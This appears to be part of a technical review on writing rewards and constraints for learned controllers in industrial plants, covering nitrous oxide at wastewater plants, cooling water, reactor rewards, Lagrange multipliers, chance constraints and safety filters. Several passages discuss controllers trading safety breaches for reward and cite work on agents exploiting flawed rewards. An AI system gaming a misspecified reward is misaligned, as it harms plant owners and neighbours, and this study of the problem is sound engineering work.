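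Researchers often score control strategies for these plants with two indices, which Flores-Alsina, Arnell and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing effluent quality, economic cost and greenhouse gas emissions*, set out. The effluent quality index adds up the pollutants in the discharged water. The operational cost index adds up energy, sludge, chemicals and heating, and takes account of the methane that the plant produces. Neither index includes N₂O. The learned controller in *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025), which the researchers tested on a simulated plant, minimises a weighted sum of two such indices:

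c = EQ + 0.3 · OCI

EQ stands for effluent quality and OCI for operating cost, and the formula has no greenhouse term.

Plants have reasons for leaving the gas out of their objectives. According to NRDC (2026), a US environmental group, their main aim is to comply with discharge limits, and they avoid measures that could raise customers' bills. NRDC therefore considers it crucial to have rules that require monitoring or limit emissions.

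To find out what effect the omission could have, Flores-Alsina and colleagues simulated a plant with oxygen setpoints from 1 to 3 grams per cubic metre. Low setpoints saved electricity and money. But the bacteria no longer converted all the ammonium, the intermediate product nitrite accumulated, and the increase in N₂O emissions more than cancelled the carbon dioxide saved at the power station. High setpoints cost more, but they improved the quality of the discharged water and lowered total emissions.

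The standard model of the process did not include the reactions that form N₂O, so these had to be added first. A controller trained in a simulator without those reactions gets no information about the gas, even if someone later adds it to the reward.

The trade-off also depends on where the electricity comes from. The simulation assumed coal power, at 0.94 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so one extra kilogram of N₂O offset the emissions avoided by saving about 317 kilowatt-hours. Stentoft and colleagues report that emissions from Danish electricity ranged from 42 to 162 grams per kilowatt-hour over a single day in January 2019. At those values, the same kilogram offsets a saving of roughly 1,800 to 7,100 kilowatt-hours. As power grids become cleaner, an objective based only on electricity use becomes a poorer guide to a plant's emissions.

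Measurements at working plants are less alarming than the simulation. Gutenberger, Downing and colleagues (2025), in *Emissions, Energy, and Performance*, compared two full-scale basins in Green Bay, Wisconsin. Over seven months, they lowered the oxygen setpoint in one basin from 3 to 0.3 milligrams per litre (equivalent to grams per cubic metre) while keeping the other at 3. At low oxygen, the test basin needed 22 to 30% less air. Its N₂O emissions rose when the setpoint reached 0.5, but later returned to roughly their earlier level as the process adapted.

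This result is limited because both N₂O sensors were in the test basin, so the comparison is with that basin's own past, and a probe failure in August ended the measurements before winter. The slow change may also have contributed to the result. The researchers found that aeration intensity strongly affected how much N₂O escaped, and they stress the need for stable control. A learned controller that moved the setpoint every few minutes might not give the bacteria the same chance to adapt.

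The same changes can save energy and reduce N₂O. *Mitigating nitrous oxide emissions*, a study at another full-scale plant, found that changes that reduced N₂O also cut aeration energy by 20% without affecting nutrient removal. An energy-saving controller therefore may or may not raise emissions at a given plant.

*How low DO nutrient removal can achieve ESG goals*, a consultant's trade article in Wastewater Digest, cites an estimate that low-oxygen operation keeps its carbon advantage as long as no more than an extra 0.1 to 0.5% of the incoming nitrogen escapes as N₂O. That margin is small compared with the variation in measurements at full-scale plants, which the Danish water association DANVA reports range from 0 to 14.6%. In the plant that Flores-Alsina and colleagues simulated, which receives 1,140 kg of nitrogen a day, an extra 0.5% would have the same warming effect as about 2.7 tonnes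 of carbon dioxide a day.

Installing a sensor only partly solves the problem. *Nitrous oxide emissions from two full-scale membrane-aerated biofilm reactors* (Uri-Carreño, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a year of N₂O measurements at a plant in Odense, Denmark. Readings from the sensor in the water drifted between calibrations, and the researchers had to correct them afterwards. The estimated share of nitrogen that escaped as N₂O ranged from 0.6 to 5.5%, depending on the assumptions behind the calculation, so a reward that used this estimate would also depend heavily on those assumptions.

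A controller can still work with an estimate. Stentoft and colleagues ran theirs on 51 days of data from a small Danish plant, with objectives that included clean water, low electricity use, low cost and low warming effect. The warming objective, which included N₂O, reduced daily greenhouse emissions by 35 to 43% on average compared with the other strategies. These emissions came from a model rather than measurements, so the result shows how much the choice of objective can affect the controller's decisions, but not how much N₂O the real plant would have released. The clean-water objective had a similar warming effect, even though it contained no greenhouse term.

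### Costs that fall on another unit or on the neighbours

A controller usually runs one part of a plant, and its reward usually covers the costs of that part. In a wastewater plant, the sludge goes to a heated tank called a digester, where microbes turn some of it into gas the plant can burn for energy. The liquid left over from the treated sludge carries nitrogen back to the aeration tanks. If a controller's reward covered only the digester's energy balance, the extra load on the aeration tanks would not lower that reward.

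Flores-Alsina and colleagues simulated storing this liquid during the day, when the plant is busy, and returning it at night. The discharged water became slightly cleaner, but the plant cost more to run. Greenhouse emissions hardly changed unless the oxygen setpoint in the aeration tanks was very low. The effect of a decision about the sludge therefore depended on a setpoint elsewhere in the plant, which is hard to capture in an objective for either unit alone. Their simulations also suggest that recovering more energy from the digester can raise total emissions.

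Cooling can strain water supplies outside the plant. EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, notes that water-cooled chillers use less energy than air-cooled ones but much more water. The data-centre company CyrusOne reports in *The Path to a Net Water-Positive Data Center* that its largest site, in Carrollton, Texas, used 13.3 million gallons of water (about 50 million litres) in 2019 with a cooling system that relied partly on water. In 2020 the company switched to a design that cools without water, because its own assessment had shown that water was scarce in the region. Water use at the site fell by 65%. The site's power usage effectiveness, the total energy divided by the energy that the computers use, rose from 1.37 to 1.39, which means that cooling and other overheads used about 5% more energy for the same amount of computing.

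These figures come from the operator and describe a new design rather than new setpoints. But a similar trade-off arises from hour to hour in a plant with both wet and dry cooling. If its controller minimises only electricity use, it will use wet cooling more, and where water is scarce, other people who depend on the same supply bear part of the harm.

Power stations also use water, so the local figure does not cover total use either. Mokkapati and Das, in a preprint whose corresponding author works for a cooling company, compare dry cooling with a method that first cools the air by evaporating water. They estimate that, across 12 US sites, evaporation reduces the electricity used for cooling by a median of 30% and uses about 30 to 210 litres of water at the site for each kilowatt-hour saved. In their view, this moves the burden on water supplies from the power grid to the site without reducing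 it.

In a plant that always cools with water, saving electricity does not have to increase water use. The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* explains that the water use of cooling towers depends on how much heat they must remove and on the efficiency of each step. If a building gives off 1,000 kW of heat and its chillers draw 200 kW, the towers must remove 1,200 kW. Better setpoints that cut the chillers' power to 180 kW would reduce that load to 1,180 kW, and evaporation would fall by nearly 2% if its share of the cooling stayed the same. The chiller trial may have worked this way, but Luo and colleagues give no figures for water.

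### The record of actual harm

The chiller trial reports no accident or near miss caused by an omitted outcome. The Darmstadt heating trial comes a little closer to showing such harm, since it reports a small, unexplained fall in energy efficiency.

The clearest measured side effect comes from Odense, where no learned controller was in use. Operators had trouble with iron sulphide deposits and with sulphide that inhibited the bacteria, so they added a simple rule that blew extra air into the tanks whenever an electrical measurement of the water's chemistry fell too low. Uri-Carreño and colleagues found that this rule, which did not account for N₂O, increased the amount of the gas escaping from the water. The harm was limited, since on average less than 0.9% of the incoming nitrogen escaped as N₂O, compared with the 1.6% that the UN's climate panel uses as its standard value. The researchers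 detected the side effect because they were measuring the gas continuously.

Few learned controllers run real plants, so even a high rate of harm would produce few cases. Developers and vendors also write most of the deployment reports, including the one on the butadiene column. Everyone who wrote the chiller paper worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and staff of the company that supplied the mixing and aeration control technology helped write the Green Bay report. These people know their plants well and can report problems frankly, as Luo and colleagues do at length. But they tend to measure what the controller was supposed to improve and the limits it was supposed to respect, and those measurements would not reveal harm to an outcome that nobody had specified.

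## How should the reward be written and revised?

A reward is a single number, but a plant's owners usually want several things, such as a product within specification, low energy use, little wear and no dangerous temperatures. Whoever writes the reward has to decide how to weigh these goals against each other. They make some of these decisions deliberately and others without noticing, when they choose units or a planning horizon.

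### Turning several aims into one number

The usual method is a weighted sum:

r(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + … + w_N r_N(s, a)

Each function r_n scores one aim, given the state s and action a, and w_n is that aim's weight. According to *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a robotics paper, designers have to tune both the weights and the functions.

A reward weight means little without the units of the quantity it multiplies. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for a simulated chemical reactor penalises the square of the valve opening with a weight of 1 and the square of the concentration error with a weight of 1,000,000. The valve opening runs from 0 to 1 and the concentration errors are small numbers, so these weights don't mean that concentration matters a million times more. A concentration error of 0.001 adds a penalty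 of 1, the same as a fully open valve. If concentration were measured in a unit a thousand times smaller, a weight of 1 would produce the same reward.

That reward also multiplies its penalties by a factor that rises from zero at the start of a run to one at the end and is only about 0.08 halfway through. Training on it therefore does little to discourage errors early in the run. This is reasonable if only the final state matters, but not if the plant sells what it makes during the run.

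Most process-control rewards contain a term for tracking error, the distance between a measurement and its setpoint. Many also penalise abrupt moves, because they wear out valves and upset equipment downstream. The reward in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, combines a tracking term with penalties for aggressive moves and excessive control effort.

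*Intelligent Collaborative Optimization for Rubber Tyre Film Production* (2025) scales its reward terms so that none dominates the others. The error term, 2·exp(−e), equals 2 when the error e is zero. A progress term adds or subtracts up to 0.3, depending on whether the error is smaller than the best so far. The move penalty is 0.05 times the square of the change in the action. Near the target, reducing the error by about 0.025 offsets the penalty for a one-unit move, so the penalty discourages only moves that barely reduce the error.

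Bonuses for approaching the target help an algorithm learn, but they can change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes a guidance term that grows as the system nears its goal. The paper's theorem on rewards that lead to an optimal policy requires this term's weight to be zero.

Engineers can avoid some arbitrary weights by expressing every term of the reward in money. In *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC*, Azzam, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller for the energy system of a university campus in Stuttgart. Its cost function includes the cost of gas and electricity, wear from each start of the heat and power unit, and €10 for every megawatt-hour that passes through the battery. A small extra penalty for abrupt changes stopped the controller from switching rapidly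 between settings and raised costs by only 0.10%. The function has no separate term for emissions, so a reward expressed in money can still be incomplete.

### A reward for a polymerisation reactor

A published reward for a polymerisation reactor shows how much can depend on a reward's details. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, simulated a one-cubic-metre tank in which a monomer turns into a polymer and releases heat. Every half hour, the controller adjusts the temperature of the cooling jacket and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. In the start-up task, it must raise the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kilograms per cubic metre while holding the temperature at 350 K (77 °C). If the reactor gets too hot, at roughly 365 K in this model, the reaction can speed itself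 up uncontrollably (thermal runaway).

The reward at each step is

r = −1000 if e_T < −50, and otherwise r = Δe + b

The progress term Δe is the decrease in total error since the previous step. The total error is the sum of the absolute values of the concentration error, in kilograms per cubic metre, and the temperature error, in kelvin. An error of one kelvin therefore counts as much as an error of one kilogram per cubic metre, a weighting that comes from the units rather than from any estimate of damage.

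Over a whole run, the progress terms add up to the error at the start minus the error at the end. A detour therefore takes almost nothing off the total reward. If the total error grows by 5 and shrinks by 5 in the next step, the controller loses 5 points and then gains 5. The discount factor of 0.9 reduces the later gain to 4.5, so the net loss is half a point.

The bonus b applies only when the concentration is within 2 kilograms per cubic metre of its setpoint and the temperature is within 1 K of its own. The worse of the two errors determines the bonus, which falls from 10 points at the exact target to zero at the edge of this band. Over a 100-hour run of 200 steps, the bonuses could add up to 2,000 points before discounting, compared with 100 points for all the progress in a start-up. The reward therefore depends mostly on staying at the target.

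The paper's text describes the −1000 as a penalty for the reactor temperature dropping below −50 °C, and calls this thermal runaway. But a runaway reactor is too hot, and the coolant never goes below 27 °C. The formula is more plausible, because its e_T is the tracking error rather than the temperature. If the sign convention matches that of a PID loop, the penalty applies when the reactor is more than 50 K too hot, which is above 400 K for a setpoint of 350 K.

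On that reading, the penalty starts about 35 K above the temperature at which runaway begins. A reactor that reached 370 K and recovered would lose some progress points and bonuses but would not incur the penalty. Discounting also weakens the penalty when a runaway is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.9 per half hour, a penalty of 1,000 counts for about 122 points if it comes ten hours later, and for only about 6 if it comes a day later, which is less than the bonus for one step at the target.

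The reward has no terms for energy, feed costs or abrupt moves. One trained policy still moved the controls smoothly, and Durkin and colleagues suggest this was because it had learned that unnecessary adjustments are penalized. Since the reward contains no such penalty, the smoothness probably came from the training data or the training method, and a different algorithm might not reproduce it.

*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025), a later paper by three members of the same team, uses a different reward for the reactor. It divides concentration by 100 and temperature by 350 before squaring the errors and adding them. An error of 1 kilogram per cubic metre therefore gets the same penalty as an error of 3.5 K. A temperature of 365 K, the approximate runaway point, is penalised as much as a concentration error of 4.3 kilograms per cubic metre. At that temperature, a controller that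 gets the concentration right still receives 48% of the full bonus for being near the target.

The later reward penalises abrupt moves but has no term for runaway. Instead, the controller relies on a separate penalty for combinations of states and actions unlike those in its training data. Both rewards were written for the same reactor and nearly the same task, but they differ greatly in how they treat a dangerous temperature.

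### A penalty is a price

A policy that maximises expected reward treats a penalty as something it can afford to pay. Suppose that running a reactor hotter earns 20 extra points per batch and that breaching a temperature limit costs 1,000. If running hotter raises the probability of a breach by Δp, the policy gains whenever

20 > 1000 · Δp

which means whenever Δp is below 2%. This assumes that the breach has no other cost in the reward. If it also ended the batch and cost the controller another 100 points that it would have earned, the break-even point would fall to about 1.8%.

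If the added risk is 1%, the policy gains 2,000 points over 100 batches and causes one extra breach on average, which leaves it 1,000 points ahead. If the real damage from a breach is worth 50,000 points, the owners lose a net 48,000. With a penalty of 50,000, the policy would take the extra risk only if it were below 1 in 2,500 per batch.

Engineers can check a reward by working out which risks it would reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this check to published rewards for self-driving cars by finding the mix of successful drives and crashes that scores the same as staying parked. For one reward, the break-even point was one successful drive for every three crashes. On a one-kilometre route, counting each crash as half a route, driving would score as well as staying parked even if the car crashed about every 0.83 km.

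The equivalent question for a plant is how many breaches a year would still leave the controller with a higher reward than the baseline. Few papers explain their penalties this way. QuarticGym, a library of simulated processes, also has a default error reward of −1000, which suggests the figure may be a convenient round number rather than an estimate of damage.

A very large penalty can obscure the small differences in reward from which the algorithm learns everyday operation. Owners who would never accept a breach need a hard limit, because a larger penalty only makes the controller less likely to accept a breach in exchange for other rewards.

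### What the controller leaves behind at its horizon

Economic model predictive control minimises an operating cost, rather than the distance from a setpoint, over a limited horizon of N steps:

J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N)

Here ℓ is the cost of each step, given the state x and the control action u, and V is the value assigned to the final state. Without V, anything left in storage at the horizon is worth nothing, so the controller may use it up.

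Suppose a tank holds 4 megawatt-hours of heat at six in the evening. Heat costs €50 per megawatt-hour tonight and will cost €120 at seven tomorrow morning. A controller that plans six hours ahead empties the tank, because this saves €200 before midnight. By the time its plan includes the morning peak, the tank is empty. If the boilers have no spare capacity to refill it overnight, the plant pays €480 for heat it could have kept.

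A terminal value gives the leftover heat a price. At €100 per megawatt-hour, using the heat tonight saves €50 and gives up €100, so the controller keeps it. The price has to be about right, because at €150 the controller would keep the heat through the morning peak as well.

A terminal constraint instead requires a certain amount to remain. In *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch* (2025), the battery must end each planning horizon exactly at a reference charge. This prevents the controller from running the battery down, but a disturbance can make the required level impossible to reach.

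Azzam and colleagues softened the constraint for this reason. They first calculated an eight-day operating plan that ended in the same state as it began. They then penalized the controller if the end of its horizon departed from this plan. They tested 14 horizons, from 20 minutes to three days, with eight penalty weights, including zero. Without the penalty, costs came close to the plan's only when the horizon covered several days. With a large enough weight, they were close at every horizon. With the standard settings and a 24-hour horizon, costs over three days were 0.77% higher than the plan's.

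These simulations used perfect forecasts and a plant identical to the controller's model, so a real plant would probably do worse. The eight-day plan barely used the storage tank, but the controller moved the tank's level across much of its range and reversed its heat flow about 410 times in three days, compared with seven reversals for the battery. Azzam and colleagues explain that the tank's level hardly affected the cost, so the objective did little to constrain it. If frequent reversals damaged a real tank, the reported cost would not reflect the damage.

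An existing control policy can also supply the missing value. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) builds the terminal cost and constraints from a given policy instead of a fixed steady state. A plant could use its baseline controller as that policy, although the terminal cost would still include only the costs in the stated objective.

Outcomes that unfold over months need a different remedy, because no practical horizon is long enough to include them. The campus controller's reward penalizes battery wear as it occurs, rather than waiting for the battery to fail. A reward with a five-minute step could account for a chiller's running hours in the same way, if engineers can estimate the cost of each hour.

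### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment and trade contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with a contract that specifies what an agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts almost never do this. Their drafters cannot think of every circumstance, further drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some outcomes. Rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

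Incomplete contracts often work because people fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases. Law, custom and the fear of dismissal supply an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such implied term, so it will ignore the vase in its path.

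The same applies to plant operators. An operator told to save energy would probably not let the building become damp, because everyone understands that the instruction has limits. A learned controller may be given the same written instruction without these implied limits, so an energy target that worked well for years with human operators is not necessarily a safe reward.

Contract theory also suggests that weaker incentives, or even a fixed salary, are sometimes better. Holmström and Milgrom, whose 1991 work Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, showed that rewarding a measurable task too strongly can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. For example, paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving.

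This advice needs adapting for a plant. If energy is the only term in the reward, halving its weight changes nothing, because the same setpoint still scores highest. The weight matters only when another term favors a different setpoint. In the invented chilled-water example, the controller chooses 12 °C when the reward contains only the energy term, and the true cost is 124. If the engineers add a penalty of (x − 7)² for departing from the customary 7 °C, the controller chooses 9 °C, where the true cost is 91. With half the energy weight, it chooses 8 °C, where the true cost is 92. The reward still contains no term for humidity, so the penalty lowers the true cost only because the customary setpoint happened to keep the building dry.

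### Looking for missing terms

In a structured hazard review, such as a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if flow were higher or lower than intended, absent, or reversed. For a learned controller, the team could also ask what would happen if a permitted setpoint stayed at its limit for a month. Otherwise, the team may miss the harm, because these studies are designed mainly to find departures from the intended design, and cooling-tower fans running at full speed all night are working as intended. The team may also not include anyone who would bear the harm, such as a neighbour.

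Interviews can draw out what operators know, but much of this knowledge is tacit. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz note that it is hard to document and that many senior operators are retiring. The facility managers in the Google and DeepMind chiller trial could judge a particular situation better than they could list rules. Designers may therefore learn more by showing operators simulated days under the proposed controller and asking what they would have changed. Their answers will still cover only harms they can recognise from the screen.

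Engineers can also use behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in past operating records. This can preserve a useful precaution that nobody wrote down, but it also copies bad habits. In the polymerisation study, Durkin and colleagues scored policies on a scale where 0 was the worst run in the training data and 100 the best. On the task of moving from the hotter grade of polymer back to the cooler one, the training runs averaged 41.4 and the cloned policy scored 4.7, because it had learned the slow corrections common in the records. On the reverse task, the cloned policy scored 72.6 and the training runs averaged 52.6. The records came from automatic controllers with randomly chosen tuning, so the results illustrate how copying works but are not evidence of how skilled operators behave.

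Implicit Q-learning, which favours the actions in the data that do better under the written reward, averaged 92.0 over the three tasks, compared with 39.5 for cloning. But if operators made slow changes to protect something that the reward omits, this method would treat their caution as poor performance and discard it.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from an operator's behaviour, but several rewards can explain the same choices. An operator who always keeps chilled water at 7 °C may be preventing damp, protecting a pump or following a habit from a previous job. Engineers cannot tell which from the records alone, so they still have to ask the operator.

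### Rewards that allow for their own uncertainty

Some researchers try to make a controller rely less on its reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes an algorithm that trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and collects several ratings of that action. Where the networks or the raters disagree, the algorithm gives the reward less weight. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases in which the agent exploited a flawed reward.

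The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with artificial raters in place of people. The method also assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates disagree. This assumption suits a reward that is noisy or untested in some region, but an omitted outcome may cause no disagreement. If every rater looks only at energy use, they will all rate 12 °C chilled water highly, and the algorithm will treat the reward as reliable even though following it makes the building damp.

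Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention the related idea that an agent uncertain about its objective has a reason to value human input. For this to work in a plant, people would still need to notice the harm and have a way to get their objections to the controller.

### Revising the reward

Parties to a contract sometimes leave it incomplete on purpose and renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe planned changes to a reward as the equivalent of this renegotiation. Planning for changes makes sense at a plant, where the first winter or the first change of feedstock may reveal an outcome that nobody had considered.

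Changing the reward can be technically easy. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025), a promotional account of a learned process controller, advertises that operators can adjust the reward "on the fly", even after training. The system updates its model of the plant at regular intervals. Operators can therefore respond quickly to new priorities, but the controller in use may differ from the one that engineers tested.

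A small revision can have a large effect. Suppose the chilled-water reward gains 4 points for every degree of warmer water and loses w points per degree through some other penalty. The best setpoint is 6 °C if w is 4.1 and 12 °C if w is 3.9. A 5% change in one weight moves the plant from one end of its range to the other, and tests run at 6 °C provide little evidence about operation at 12 °C.

A revision therefore needs much the same testing as a new controller. Engineers can keep this work manageable by collecting changes for a scheduled review, recording the reason for each one and keeping the previous version ready to restore. But a known gap may then stay open until the next review. In the meantime, engineers can return the plant to its baseline controller or narrow the range of permitted setpoints.

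## Can constraints make up for an incomplete reward?

Engineers who cannot decide how heavily to penalize an outcome can set a limit on it instead. Luo and colleagues did this in the chiller trial, partly because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values for breaches. A limit is meant to stop the controller from accepting a breach in exchange for more reward elsewhere, as it could with a penalty. But some limits are enforced more strictly than others, and someone still has to think of them.

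### Limits on average, with a probability, and at every step

A constrained decision problem adds limits to the usual search for the best policy π:

maximise E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

subject to u_t ∈ U at every step t, and to a limit on the plant's state

Here u_t stands for the setpoints sent at step t and U for the permitted ones. The limit on the state x can take three forms:

- **On average:** E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d
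- **With a stated probability:** P[x_t ∈ X for every t] ≥ 1 − ω
- **At every step:** x_t ∈ X for every t, without exception

In the first form, c_t is a cost, such as the number of degrees above a threshold, and d is the total cost the owners will accept. In the other forms, X is the set of permitted states and ω is the accepted probability of a breach.

A controller can meet a limit on an average while often exceeding that limit. Chilled water that spends half its time at 5 °C and half at 9 °C meets an average limit of 7 °C, but the building may be damp half the time. Bloor and colleagues note that research on constrained reinforcement learning typically uses averages because they suit the algorithms, but that this is usually insufficient for engineering systems. Averages are suitable for harms that add up, such as a month's water use.

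How strict a limit on the probability of a breach is depends heavily on whether it applies to each step or to a whole run. A 1% chance of a breach at each five-minute step means about three breaches a day on average. If the steps were independent, only about 5.5% of days would have no breach. Real breaches tend to cluster, so more days would have none, but the days with breaches would have more of them.

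An action constraint can hold at every step, but a strict limit on the plant's state is only as reliable as the model that predicts that state. Luo and colleagues thought they could not guarantee their limits on future sensor readings. They designed the controller to stay within these limits if its predictions were correct, and the building managers tolerated a small amount of violation.

A policy trained in a simulator only has to respect the limits once training is finished, but an algorithm that learns on the plant has to be safe from its first action. The chiller controller kept learning on the real plant, so even the actions it tried in order to gather data had to pass its safety checks before it took them.

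### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts by itself until the limit holds on average. If J(π) is the expected reward and C(π) the expected cost, the algorithm works with

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

It runs the current policy and estimates C. It then improves the policy, counting each unit of cost as a loss of λ. Finally it updates the multiplier,

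λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

where η is a step size, and starts again. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare.

Suppose the engineers in the invented chilled-water example remember humidity and limit its cost to 3. With λ at zero, the controller chooses 12 °C, where the humidity cost is 48. If η is 0.05, one update raises λ to 2.25. The controller then chooses about 8.3 °C, which is colder than the limit requires, so λ gradually falls and settles at 2/3. There, the controller chooses 9 °C and the humidity cost is exactly 3.

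The final multiplier also shows the owners that tightening the humidity limit slightly would raise the energy cost by about two-thirds of a unit for each unit of humidity cost avoided.

The search for a multiplier does not always settle smoothly. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods on a simulated cart that balances a pole. In the balancing task, the method with a multiplier earned an average return of 34.0 (standard deviation 33.4), compared with 88.5 for unconstrained training. The paper attributes the variation to multipliers that oscillated and penalised the policy too heavily before they stabilised. In a second task, a fixed penalty reduced the share of steps that breached the constraint from 35.0% to 18.3%. A filter that corrected unsafe actions eliminated breaches in both tasks without lowering the return,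 but the cart suited this method well because the filter's model predicted the cart's position almost perfectly.

*Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) notes that step-by-step filters typically need a very precise model of the system. Many plants don't have one. The paper uses Lagrange multipliers to control heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide injection.

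### Chance constraints with a safety margin

A chance constraint sets the highest acceptable probability of a breach. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) shows how to train a policy that respects one, using a method called oracle-assisted constrained Q-learning.

1. A neural network Q learns to predict the total future reward of each action in each state.
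2. For each limit, written as g ≤ 0, another network G learns to predict the highest value that g will reach between now and the end of the batch. The researchers call this worst value an oracle.
3. The controller chooses the action u with the highest Q among those that satisfy G(x, u) + b ≤ 0, where b is a safety margin, or back-off.
4. After training, the engineers simulate many batches, count how many stay within the limits, and adjust b until the proportion reaches 1 − ω.

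The second step lets the controller act ahead of time, which the paper compares to a driver who has to brake well before reaching a wall. The fourth step makes the margin as small as the chosen probability allows.

The method was tested on a simulated 240-hour batch in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural colouring. The controller set the light and the nitrate feed every 20 hours. Nitrate had to stay below 800 milligrams per litre, and the ratio of product to biomass could not exceed 11 milligrams per gram. Adding margins cut the share of batches that broke at least one limit from 82% to 1%, while the final product concentration fell only from 0.169 to 0.166.

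The 1% comes from about four failures in 400 simulated batches. It also assumes that the simulator models the process correctly apart from random variation in a few parameters and the starting concentrations. If the simulator omitted a reaction, the true probability could be quite different.

It also matters whether breaches are counted per limit or per batch. *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, a conference paper on the same work, tunes the margin for each limit separately. If each limit is breached in 1% of batches, two limits can lead to breaches in up to 2% of batches, and 24 limits in up to 24%.

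The method is designed to be safe in use, but at the start of training the algorithm chose 99% of its actions at random, without checking them against the limits. The researchers recommend doing the initial training in a simulator.

### Filters that correct unsafe actions

A filter sits between the policy and the plant. The policy proposes an action, and if the filter's model predicts that the action would be unsafe, the filter replaces it with the closest one that the model predicts would be safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, describes this replacement as a projection.

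One common design uses a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In a version for controllers that act at regular intervals, the filter requires

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(x_t)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. For a tank that must stay below 80 °C, h could be 80 minus the temperature. With κ = 0.2, the tank may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step. At 70 °C the margin is 10 degrees, so the next temperature may be at most 72 °C. If the policy proposes enough heating to reach 75 °C, the filter reduces it. At 79 °C, the tank may warm by only 0.2 degrees.

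The equipment must be able to enforce the constraint. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main challenge is finding a valid function for a system with bounded inputs. For example, a filter meant to keep a reactor below 364 K will fail if the cooling jacket, even at full power, cannot stop the temperature from rising further once it reaches 360 K. The safe region must then end at a lower temperature, and finding that temperature requires a good model of the reaction.

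Filters that rely on approximate models can allow small constraint violations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes one for a power grid that left voltage violations of up to about 1% of the nominal value, and explains that such a filter gives no hard guarantee without a fallback. Engineers can enforce limits on commands by building a network whose output layer cannot produce a value outside the permitted range.

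A filter that substitutes the closest safe action does not necessarily choose the best one, as Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues point out. A policy trained without its filter may also keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the filter intervenes constantly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) therefore trains the policy with the filter it will use in operation. Frequent corrections can cause problems during training too, because the algorithm may learn from the action the policy proposed even though the plant received a different one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training term that rewards the policy for proposing actions close to the corrected ones.

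Durkin and colleagues tested a related kind of filter on their simulated polymerisation reactor. It has no explicit temperature limit. Instead, a neural network learns to predict a cost, the sum of the absolute errors in polymer concentration and temperature. The researchers built the network so that, in any given state, the predicted cost forms a bowl over the possible actions, with a single lowest point. When the policy proposes an action a in state s, the filter moves it a short way downhill:

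a ← a − η · ∇ĉ(s, a)

where ĉ is the predicted cost and ∇ĉ its slope with respect to the action.

The filter helped a weak policy much more than a strong one. On a scale where 100 is the best run in the training data, the average score of the policy that copied past actions rose from 39.5 to 71.3. The average for the policy trained by implicit Q-learning hardly changed, from 92.0 to 92.3. In the start-up task, its average fell slightly, from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

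These scores measure how well the reactor followed its setpoints, and the study does not report how many temperature breaches occurred. Durkin and colleagues report that, on the hardest task, the copying policy with the filter stayed within safe bounds but overshot more at the start. Such a filter would move the reactor towards a badly chosen setpoint just as it would towards a good one.

The study also tried an ordinary network in place of the bowl-shaped one. The ordinary network predicted costs more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but its corrections worked less well. For the coolant temperature, the two networks often recommended changes in opposite directions. A filter needs accurate predictions of what an action would change. A network can get these wrong and still predict what will happen next, mostly from the plant's current state.

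### The uncertainty margin in the chiller trial

The chiller controller discarded unsafe actions instead of correcting them. For a reading with an upper limit, it kept an action only if

μ + α · σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten networks' predictions of the reading's highest value, σ their standard deviation and u the limit. The multiplier α sets the size of the margin, and the team used α = 1.

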